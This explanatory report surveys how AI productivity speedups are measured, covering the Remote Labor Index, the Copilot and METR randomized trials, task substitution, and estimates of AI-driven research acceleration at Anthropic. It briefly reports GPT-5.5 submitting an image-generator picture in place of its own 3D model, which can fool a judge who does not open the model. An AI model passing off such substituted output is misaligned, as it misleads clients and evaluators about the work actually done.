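*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a demanding standard to much longer work. It contains 240 projects, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analyses, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The freelancers reported that the projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

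The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also lists 15.8%.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better working conditions for the agents, while the human work they had to match stayed the same. According to Scale Labs, the original agents could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, while a second agent criticized its drafts. The Center for AI Safety says this criticism improved the results.

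The human baseline is also stronger than a typical freelancer's work, because the AI has to equal the one successful human result for each project. A second freelancer would probably fall short on some of the same projects, just as maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes in METR's study.

Acceptance rates also depend on who judges the work. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of its own 3D model. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model.

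Like time horizons, these success rates leave out the AI's running time, so they are weak evidence about speed. They were also no lower on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes but cannot do music transcription that a professional can complete quickly.

The figures allow a rough estimate of the labour saved if a client tries Fable 5 on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If success is unrelated to project length, the client avoids 15.8% of the freelancers' hours, or about 4.6 hours per project on average. Even with no time spent on review, that is a speedup of only 1.19x. If checking the AI's work takes more than 4.6 hours per project, the client loses time. A client who used AI only for the kinds of work it does well could save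 much more time on those projects.

Even a very high score would not mean that AI could fully replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client, which is part of many freelancers' jobs.

### Calendar time, active time and agent time

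The duration of a piece of work can be measured in several ways. Calendar time runs from start to finish and includes nights and waiting. Active human time counts only the hours a person spends working. Summed agent time is the total running time of every agent, including agents that run in parallel.

Suppose a developer has four features to build that would each take four hours by hand. Starting on Monday and working from nine to five without a break, the developer would finish on Tuesday afternoon.

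With agents, the developer starts at nine o'clock and spends 15 minutes briefing each one. Each agent runs for two hours. The developer then spends half an hour reviewing and repairing each result, and finishes at a quarter past one on Monday.

| Time counted | By hand | With four agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active human time | 16 h | 3 h | 5.3x |
| Working hours from start to finish | 16 h | 4.25 h | 3.8x |
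| Calendar time | 32 h | 4.25 h | 7.5x |
| Human time against summed agent time | 16 h | 8 h | 2x |

Someone who timed a single agent might also divide the 16 hours for all four features by that agent's two-hour run and report an 8x speedup. That figure counts four agents' output but only one agent's time, and it omits the developer's three hours.

The relevant figure for a customer waiting for the features is 7.5x. The 5.3x figure is the saving in labour, provided the developer does something useful during the hour and a quarter spent waiting for the agents. Summed agent time is more useful for estimating computing costs. Doubling the number of agents may shorten the calendar time, but it doesn't reduce the time spent on review. If the developer had eight such features and eight agents, briefing and review would take six hours, and the active speedup would still be 5.3x.

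Running agents in parallel also makes it harder to record hours in randomized trials, because one person may be supervising several tasks at once.

An AI's speedup can be much larger when measured in calendar time instead of working hours, even with only one AI at work. In *TasteVal*, the experts worked a median of 67 hours per attempt, while the models' runs took a median of 48 hours by the clock, a difference of only 1.4x. But a model can run through the night and finish in two days, while a person who starts on a Monday and works eight hours a day would finish on Thursday of the following week. Measured by the calendar, the model would be about five times as fast.

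## Randomized trials and the disappearing group without AI

A randomized trial measures the human baseline instead of relying on a guess. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI, and time the work in both groups. They can't observe how long a particular job would have taken under the other condition, because a person who repeats a job has already learned from doing it once. But random assignment doesn't favour easy tasks or fast people, so with enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average apart from the AI. The times in the group without AI then show how long the other group would have needed without it.

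An early experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shows how far off a guessed baseline can be. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) paid freelance programmers to write a small program, advertising the job with a maximum expected time of around an hour. Freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average. Compared with the advertised hour, that is a speedup of 0.84x, which makes AI seem to slow them down. But freelancers without Copilot took 161 minutes, so the speedup compared with them was 2.3x.

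### The Copilot trial

Peng and colleagues ran the experiment in May and June 2022. They recruited 95 programmers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone wrote the same toy web server, which had to read a request and return the right response. Both groups could search the internet. Timing stopped when a program passed 12 automatic tests that the programmers could see.

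Copilot cut the average time by 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to a speedup between 1.3x and 9.1x. The interval is wide partly because each person did the task only once, so the trial compares different programmers, whose speeds vary a lot. Four people in the control group took more than 300 minutes. Without them, the control group's average would be at most 143 minutes and the speedup at most 2x.

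These times also come only from people who succeeded. In each group, 35 people completed both the task and a closing survey, so the times leave out 15 people from the control group and ten from the Copilot group. Random assignment makes the full groups similar, but the finishers may still differ. If the missing people were mostly slow, the control group lost more of its slow members, and the 2.3x estimate is too low.

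### METR's trial with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they regularly contributed to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

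Each task went through four steps:

1. The developer described a real issue, normally no more than two hours' work, and forecast how long it would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on it.
3. With AI allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. With AI disallowed, they could still use search engines.
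4. The developer submitted the change, usually revised it after another developer's review, and reported the total time spent.

Assigning AI by task means each developer works under both conditions, so differences in speed between people matter much less than in the Copilot trial. Defining the tasks before the coin flip also helps avoid a problem in some other studies, which count code changes or lines of code. AI can raise those numbers by making code longer or splitting it into smaller pieces.

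This design assumes that using AI on one task doesn't affect the time spent on another. That may not quite hold, because developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips and sometimes worked on several at once.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Allowing AI made the work slower:

| | Change in completion time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64x |
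| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of any particular size.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts from before the coin flips. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that, in simplified form, is

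log T = α + β × A + γ × log F + noise

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. The coefficients α and γ turn forecasts into expected times. AI multiplies the expected time by e^β, which came out at 1.19.

That factor measures the effect of permission to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR's staff labelled, developers did not use AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. If permission alone had no effect on those tasks, using AI lengthened the other tasks by about 23%.

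The AI tools were optional, but they could still slow the developers down because the developers expected them to help and so chose to use them. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to prompt the AI, wait for it and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, which might be worth a little extra time.

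### Why the developers thought they were faster

The developers had recorded how long they spent on each task. To judge whether AI had saved time, they also had to estimate how long those tasks would have taken without it.

If a task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI allowed, a developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes. If the developers remembered their actual times correctly, they overestimated their unaided times by about half. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, where AI slowed them by only 2%, the overestimate would be 28%.

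They could tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they were wrong about how AI would affect the time that either kind of task took.

The freelancers in the Copilot trial made the opposite error, estimating that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well short of the measured gain. Peng and colleagues also asked the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, how much Copilot would have helped them, and their average answer was also 35%. METR's developers changed their estimate only from 24% to 20% after months of tasks. In both trials, estimates made after using AI were close to those made without having used it for the work, so surveys of self-reported gains may partly measure AI's reputation.

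### Why one trial found a gain and the other a loss

The two speedups, 2.3x and 0.84x, differ by a factor of 2.7. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the confidence intervals don't overlap.

| | Copilot trial | METR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Freelancers averaging six years' experience | Developers typically with over ten years' experience |
| Work | One toy web server | 246 real issues, averaging two hours |
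| Knowledge of the code | A skeleton that was new to everyone | Five years on the project |
| Standard | 12 automatic tests | The project's normal review |
| Pay | $20 to $160, more for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |

Better AI can't explain the gap, since METR's developers had much newer tools and gained less from them.

Greater experience probably explains some of it. Peng and colleagues estimate that each additional year of programming experience reduced the time Copilot saved by about eight minutes. The average saving was 90 minutes, so someone with 12 years' experience instead of six would save about 40 minutes. This estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and even if it is right, the extra experience alone would still leave a sizeable gain.

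The task also favoured Copilot. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code in the AI's training data. Participants needed almost no knowledge beyond the instructions. In METR's trial, developers complained that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project and did worse in large, complex codebases.

Familiarity with the code can turn an AI speedup into a slowdown, even with the same AI and the same task. In a hypothetical example, a fix takes 40 minutes to write, and an outsider first needs 80 minutes to find the right files. AI finds the files in 10 minutes and cuts the writing to 30, but prompting it and checking its output takes 20. The outsider's time falls from 120 minutes to 60, a speedup of 2x. A maintainer who already knows where the files are goes from 40 minutes to 50, a speedup of 0.8x. On the same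 issues, the gap in completion time between METR's contractors and maintainers was far larger than the threefold gap without AI in this example.

In METR's trial, developers slowed down more on the issues they knew better, which gives this explanation some direct support. But 246 tasks are too few to determine how much of the factor of 2.7 comes from experience, task or familiarity. Separating these would require a trial in which, for example, the same developers worked on both familiar and unfamiliar code.

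Neither figure is a good estimate of what developers gain from AI today. In 2022, Copilot suggested lines and functions to a programmer who was writing the code, while current agents complete whole tasks by themselves.

### METR's second attempt

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result of its first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new results were unreliable. The new trial included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial.

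The raw results that METR (2026) published in February do suggest an improvement:

| | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both newer intervals include zero effect. The change among returning developers is striking, but only ten of the original 16 came back, and their average result the first time may have differed from that of the full group.

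The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

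METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks people refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The cut would have mattered most to people who gained most from AI. If a developer has work that takes eight hours by hand and is twice as fast with AI, using AI on everything takes four hours and using it on half takes six. Joining the trial therefore adds two hours and pays $300, or $150 per extra hour. For a developer who is ten times as fast, it adds 3.6 hours and pays $220, or $61 per extra hour, compared with $183 at the old rate.

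### How losing the keenest users lowers the estimate

Random assignment makes the comparison fair within a trial, but it can't account for people and tasks that never enter it. The invented figures below show how much this can matter for a group of developers with 100 hours of work to do.

| Work | Hours by hand | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everything done by the keenest AI users | 20 | 6 |
| Other developers' tasks that they would hate to do by hand | 20 | 8 |
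| Other developers' remaining tasks | 60 | 58 |

With everyone included, AI reduces 100 hours to 72, a speedup of 1.39x. If the most enthusiastic users refuse to take part, it reduces 80 hours to 66, or 1.21x. If the others also withhold the tasks they would hate to do without AI, only the last row remains, and the measured speedup is 1.03x. The trial would then miss nearly all of the gain, even with fair randomization and accurate time records.

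METR notes that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. For instance, if 30% of the new developers' working hours were missing from the trial and AI halved the time for that work, the true speedup would be 1.22x instead of 1.04x. Even if AI did the missing work instantly, the speedup would be 1.49x.

But a small share of tasks can account for a large share of hours. A developer with nine two-hour tasks and one 20-hour task has 38 hours of work. If AI cuts the long task to two hours and does nothing for the others, the total falls to 20 hours, a speedup of 1.9x. Withholding the long task would reduce the measured speedup to 1x.

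This argument assumes that the people and tasks with the highest expected gains also have the highest real gains. The first trial is a reason for caution, since developers there expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. They could still have been right about where AI helps most, even if they were too optimistic on average. A developer's reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence of a tenfold speedup, but a developer who has repeatedly seen AI finish a long job in an afternoon probably has some idea which jobs to withhold from the trial. METR considers it likely that its estimate is a lower bound.

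Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. This makes the comparison within the trial less reliable. If the abandoned tasks were the longest ones, the average time without AI is too short, and the speedup again looks smaller than it is.

Running several agents at once made task times unreliable, because some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

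METR considered several other designs. Paying more for a shorter, more intensive trial might persuade people to accept working without AI. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more of the keen AI users would refuse to take part, and differences between people would again make the result noisier. Giving everyone a fixed task would also prevent them from choosing what to submit, but they would no longer be doing the familiar, real work that made the first trial valuable.

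### Control groups whose ordinary tools keep changing

Even people who agree to work without AI may have AI in their ordinary tools. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity, education and software. The practitioners already found it hard to define a realistic control group when they were interviewed in July and August 2025.

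Some studies let the control group use only basic internet search, while others give it human experts or other software. As one practitioner pointed out, programmers had code completion tools before Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures what Copilot adds to those tools. For its 2025 trial, METR also had to decide which tools to allow in the condition without AI. It banned autocomplete based on language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

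Participants in the control group may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. A practitioner pointed out that control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. METR found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings from its first trial, which is too few to change the result much. But those developers were recording their screens, which may have discouraged them from breaking the rule.

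Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a trial in which researchers didn't try to keep AI from the control group. The participants were social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents when the trial began in March. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code and surveyed them and the control group over six months. The group with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

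During the trial, 42% of the people given Claude Code used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group. If using AI doubled a researcher's output of analyses, the first group would produce 1.42 analyses for every 1.35 from the control group, a difference of 5%. This is a simplification, since some people use AI much more than others and a coding agent can do more than a chatbot. But it shows that the trial measures the effect of giving people Claude Code, which could be much smaller than the effect of using AI.

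The AI can also change during a study. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, though its name hadn't changed. Participants who start early may therefore use a different tool from those who start late. Participants also get better at using AI, so repeating a trial six months later with the same people and a new model would measure their improvement as well as the model's.

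Paskov and colleagues collected several proposals for these problems. Developers could keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers. Researchers could lend the control group restricted laptops, or let participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI, so that their data can be excluded. Researchers could also agree on standard sets of permitted tools for common types of work. Standard sets would make results easier to compare, but they would need regular updates because "what people normally use" now includes AI in many jobs.

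### Comparing a new model with an older one

METR's November pilot avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active human time on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, so METR reports a speedup of 1.8x (8 divided by 4.4). The figure is provisional because the pilot tested the method on only one task.

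The design removes much of the selection that spoiled the previous trial. Working with a slightly older model is less of a sacrifice than working by hand, and nobody can withhold a fixed task. But it leaves out the comparison with unaided work, which requires another number:

speedup of Fable 5 over no AI = speedup over Opus 4.6 × speedup of Opus 4.6 over no AI

If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast on this task as they are without AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 would make them only 1.5 times as fast. The pilot is equally consistent with both. The formula also works only if all three groups are aiming for the same result, and people without AI might not reach it in a reasonable time.

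The 1.8x is also specific to the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, and a higher or lower target could give a different figure.

Researchers could link a series of such trials, each comparing a new model with the last. If three successive models each gave a 1.8x speedup over the one before, the total speedup would be 5.8x. But errors would multiply too, and a 20% overestimate in each trial would make the total 73% too high. A reader who saw only the latest trial would keep seeing 1.8x while the speedup over unaided work grew. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the baseline hide a large overall change.

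People who would never have volunteered to give up a new model sometimes lose access to it because of an outside event. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that their changes were merged at almost the same rate as before.

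That doesn't contradict METR's 1.8x. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so these developers lost less. Some of the changes merged during those weeks were probably finished or well under way before the cut-off, and human reviewers may limit how many changes a project can accept. Developers with a better model might also make each change larger without merging more of them.

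## Which work is counted, and how fast research at Anthropic has become

People who start using AI usually change what work they do as well as how fast they do it. An engineer who can get a chart in a minute asks for 20 of them, and an analyst who used to skip a robustness check now runs it every week. To measure how much faster they have become, an evaluator has to choose whether to time the work they used to do or the work they do now.

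Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. If beef becomes expensive and shoppers switch to chicken, measured inflation is higher with last year's shopping basket than with this year's. Similarly, AI reduces the hours that some kinds of work take, and people do more of that work.

### One week with three speedups

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. In an invented example, someone works 40 hours a week with or without AI. Without AI, they spend ten hours on tasks that AI could speed up and 30 hours on the rest of the job. With AI, they spend three hours on work that would have taken 30 hours by hand, including the original ten hours of tasks, and 37 hours on work that AI doesn't speed up.

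| Work compared | Time by hand | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tasks done with AI | 30 h | 3 h | 10x |
| Everything in the new week | 67 h | 40 h | 1.7x |
| Everything in the old week | 40 h | 31 h | 1.3x |

All three speedups are correct, but none measures how much more valuable the new week is. That gain should be between 1.3x and 1.7x because of what the worker could have chosen to do.

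With AI, the old week's work takes 31 hours. The worker could spend the remaining nine hours on the same mix of work and produce 1.3 times as much as before. They chose a different mix, so they must value it at least as highly.

Without AI, the new week's work would take 67 hours. In a 40-hour week, the worker could have done about 60% of each part of it, but they chose the old mix instead. The old week must therefore have been worth at least 60% as much as the new one, so the new week is worth at most 1.7 times as much.

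Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this result under simplifying assumptions. Doing 1.3 times as much of everything has to be worth 1.3 times as much, and people have to divide their time in the way that produces the most value. They also have to know how much AI speeds up each task. People often don't know this, and they may use a tool to learn it rather than because it already saves them time. METR warns that such behaviour could even reverse the order, making uplift lower on new tasks than on old ones.

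The range between the two bounds gets wider as AI gets faster. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day between documents and code changes. If AI makes code changes twice as fast, the bounds are 1.33x and 1.5x. If AI makes code changes five times as fast, and each one originally took five times as long as a document, the bounds are 1.67x and 3x. In this second case, the value of the engineer's work increases 2.24x under the formula METR assumes for it.

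### Work that nobody would have done by hand

"Cadillac tasks" is METR's name for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose someone spends half an hour of a 40-hour week having an AI build an app that would have taken 100 hours by hand, and spends the other 39.5 hours as before. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 139.5 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 139.5 divided by 40, or about 3.5x. The uplift on old tasks is 1x, and the gain in value is probably close to 1x too.

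*Formal Uplift* reports that one of its authors started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they were worth little to him compared with the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may help explain why workers say they are two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

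Task substitution can also distort figures for a whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity by about 17%, which is roughly 0.11 × ln 5. They found that people regularly used Claude for types of task that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made the tasks people brought to it about five times as fast.

METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though its list of tasks comes from before AI, which might seem to make it a lower bound. METR's reason is that each type of task covers many different jobs, and people bring Claude the ones it speeds up most. If the fivefold speedup applied to only a fifth of the old work of each type, the gain would be about 3.5%.

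Asking people about the value of their work avoids some of these problems, because saving 100 hours on an app that nobody needed should not raise the answer much. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median estimate was between 1.4x and 2x, and respondents expected the gain to grow.

METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large. In its 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them 1.25x as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84x. If the workers in the survey overestimated as much, the survey's range would fall to between 0.9x and 1.3x. They had better tools than the developers in the trial and probably more practice with them, so they may have overestimated less.

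### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers and researchers use AI heavily, and the company has published several figures on their speedup. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The human baseline is the company's own engineers before they had coding agents.

Output per person was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, so it hardly matters which of those years Anthropic uses as the baseline. However, Tom's Hardware quotes the company as comparing with 2021 to 2025, and output had reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level by the end of 2025. If output rose steadily through 2025 and all five years count equally, including 2025 in the baseline would reduce 8x to about 7x.

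The word "typical" could also mislead. Kwa, a METR researcher who helped create the time horizon measure, points out that the 8x is an average across contributors, not a median. If nine engineers merged three times as much code as before and the tenth merged 53 times as much, the average would be 8x.

Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which the company published days after filing to go public.

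Two other figures from the spring look much lower. In a March survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of 4x for how much AI had increased their output. In April, the company wrote that the effect of AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. That statement appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks.

The 4x figure could mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a strict interpretation. Anthropic would gain as much from its AI systems as it would if every technical employee, working without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour. That work includes meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x in this sense.

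Staff may instead have been thinking of the work they now do, including tasks they would have skipped before. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that a survey of how staff used Anthropic's model provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### How 8x the code becomes 2.8x the research

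In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output, with computing power held fixed. The derivation starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on more than one kind of input:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. Kwa makes the cautious assumption that AI helps only with code. N then stays the same while C grows by a factor of M, so researcher uplift U is

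U = M^β

With M = 8 and half of researchers' time going to coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

The result depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Uplift would be 1.9x if β were 30% and 4.3x if it were 70%, and it exceeds 2x only if β is more than a third. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues and others considered reasonable, but is very unsure about it.

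#### Why the result is stable in another respect

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular answer to how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times as much code a researcher can produce per hour with AI, and σ measures how easily code and other work replace each other. More code is of little use without more of the other work when σ is low, but it can largely replace that work when σ is high.

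| σ | Coding speedup per hour needed for 8x the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If code can replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e² (about 7.4), so uplift stays close to 2.8x for a wide range of σ.

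Coding speed alone would be much less informative. If AI made researchers exactly eight times as fast at writing code, uplift would be 2.2x with σ at 0.5 and 4.5x with σ at 2. Kwa therefore prefers the amount of code, which also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

The same formula can narrow the range in the 40-hour example. The worker used to do 10 hours' worth of the tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and now does 30 hours' worth. That fits a σ of about 0.4 and a gain in value of about 1.4x.

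AI probably speeds up some kinds of code much more than others. Kwa also modelled a split between low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, and high-stakes code, where mistakes are more serious and AI helps less. If each made up half of coding time before AI, the 8x would mean a speedup of about 23x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and researcher uplift would be 2.5x. Other splits that Kwa considers plausible give an uplift between 2.3x and 2.7x.

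### Wordier code and less useful code

All these estimates treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024, but AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. METR's 2025 trial provides some evidence of how many more. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and their changes added about 1.83 times as many lines when they had access (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57).

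Dividing the 8-fold increase in code per person by 1.83 to correct for wordiness leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x. The correction is rough because the trial behind the 1.83 figure used much older models than those at Anthropic. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, so the switch from human-written to AI-written code can't explain much of it.

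Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have built a diagram of all the dependencies in a project and redone a whole statistical analysis for one sanity check. The CES model partly allows for this, because each additional line of code adds less value than the last. But it assumes that researchers stop when something else would be a better use of their time. They may instead carry on because writing code with AI is fun.

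Kwa considers two other possible errors less likely. AI could be speeding up a small share of low-stakes code enormously and doing nothing for the rest. People who rarely wrote code could also have stopped contributing, which would raise the average without anyone producing more. But Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months, so salespeople who start coding would probably lower the average.

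Nate Rush, also at METR, takes the objections more seriously. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of 1.6x. Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one measure.

A higher figure is also plausible. If AI makes researchers even 1.3 times as productive at everything other than coding, the basic estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x. That seems reasonable if coding took half of researchers' time, but uncertainty about that share alone could put the true figure below 2x.

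### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's statement in the system card was about the overall pace of its progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. To compare the two, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

When growth in computing power is left out to isolate the effect of AI, a researcher uplift of 2.8x speeds up research and development by about 1.8x, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5x. Correcting for wordier code lowers the overall speedup to between 1.4x and 1.5x, which fits "well short of" doubling much better than 1.8x does.

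By August, Anthropic was closer to the threshold. It said in a public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

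The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of its pace as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

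METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses another baseline, the speed at which Anthropic's own models improved in the past. With this baseline, no one has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, but the earlier period must be a fair comparison.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the work.

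The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
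| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

A 1.9x speedup means that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they would have in almost two years at the earlier pace. Overall, METR thinks the company is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3x or 3x. Benchmark scores may overstate or understate how much models have improved at ordinary work.

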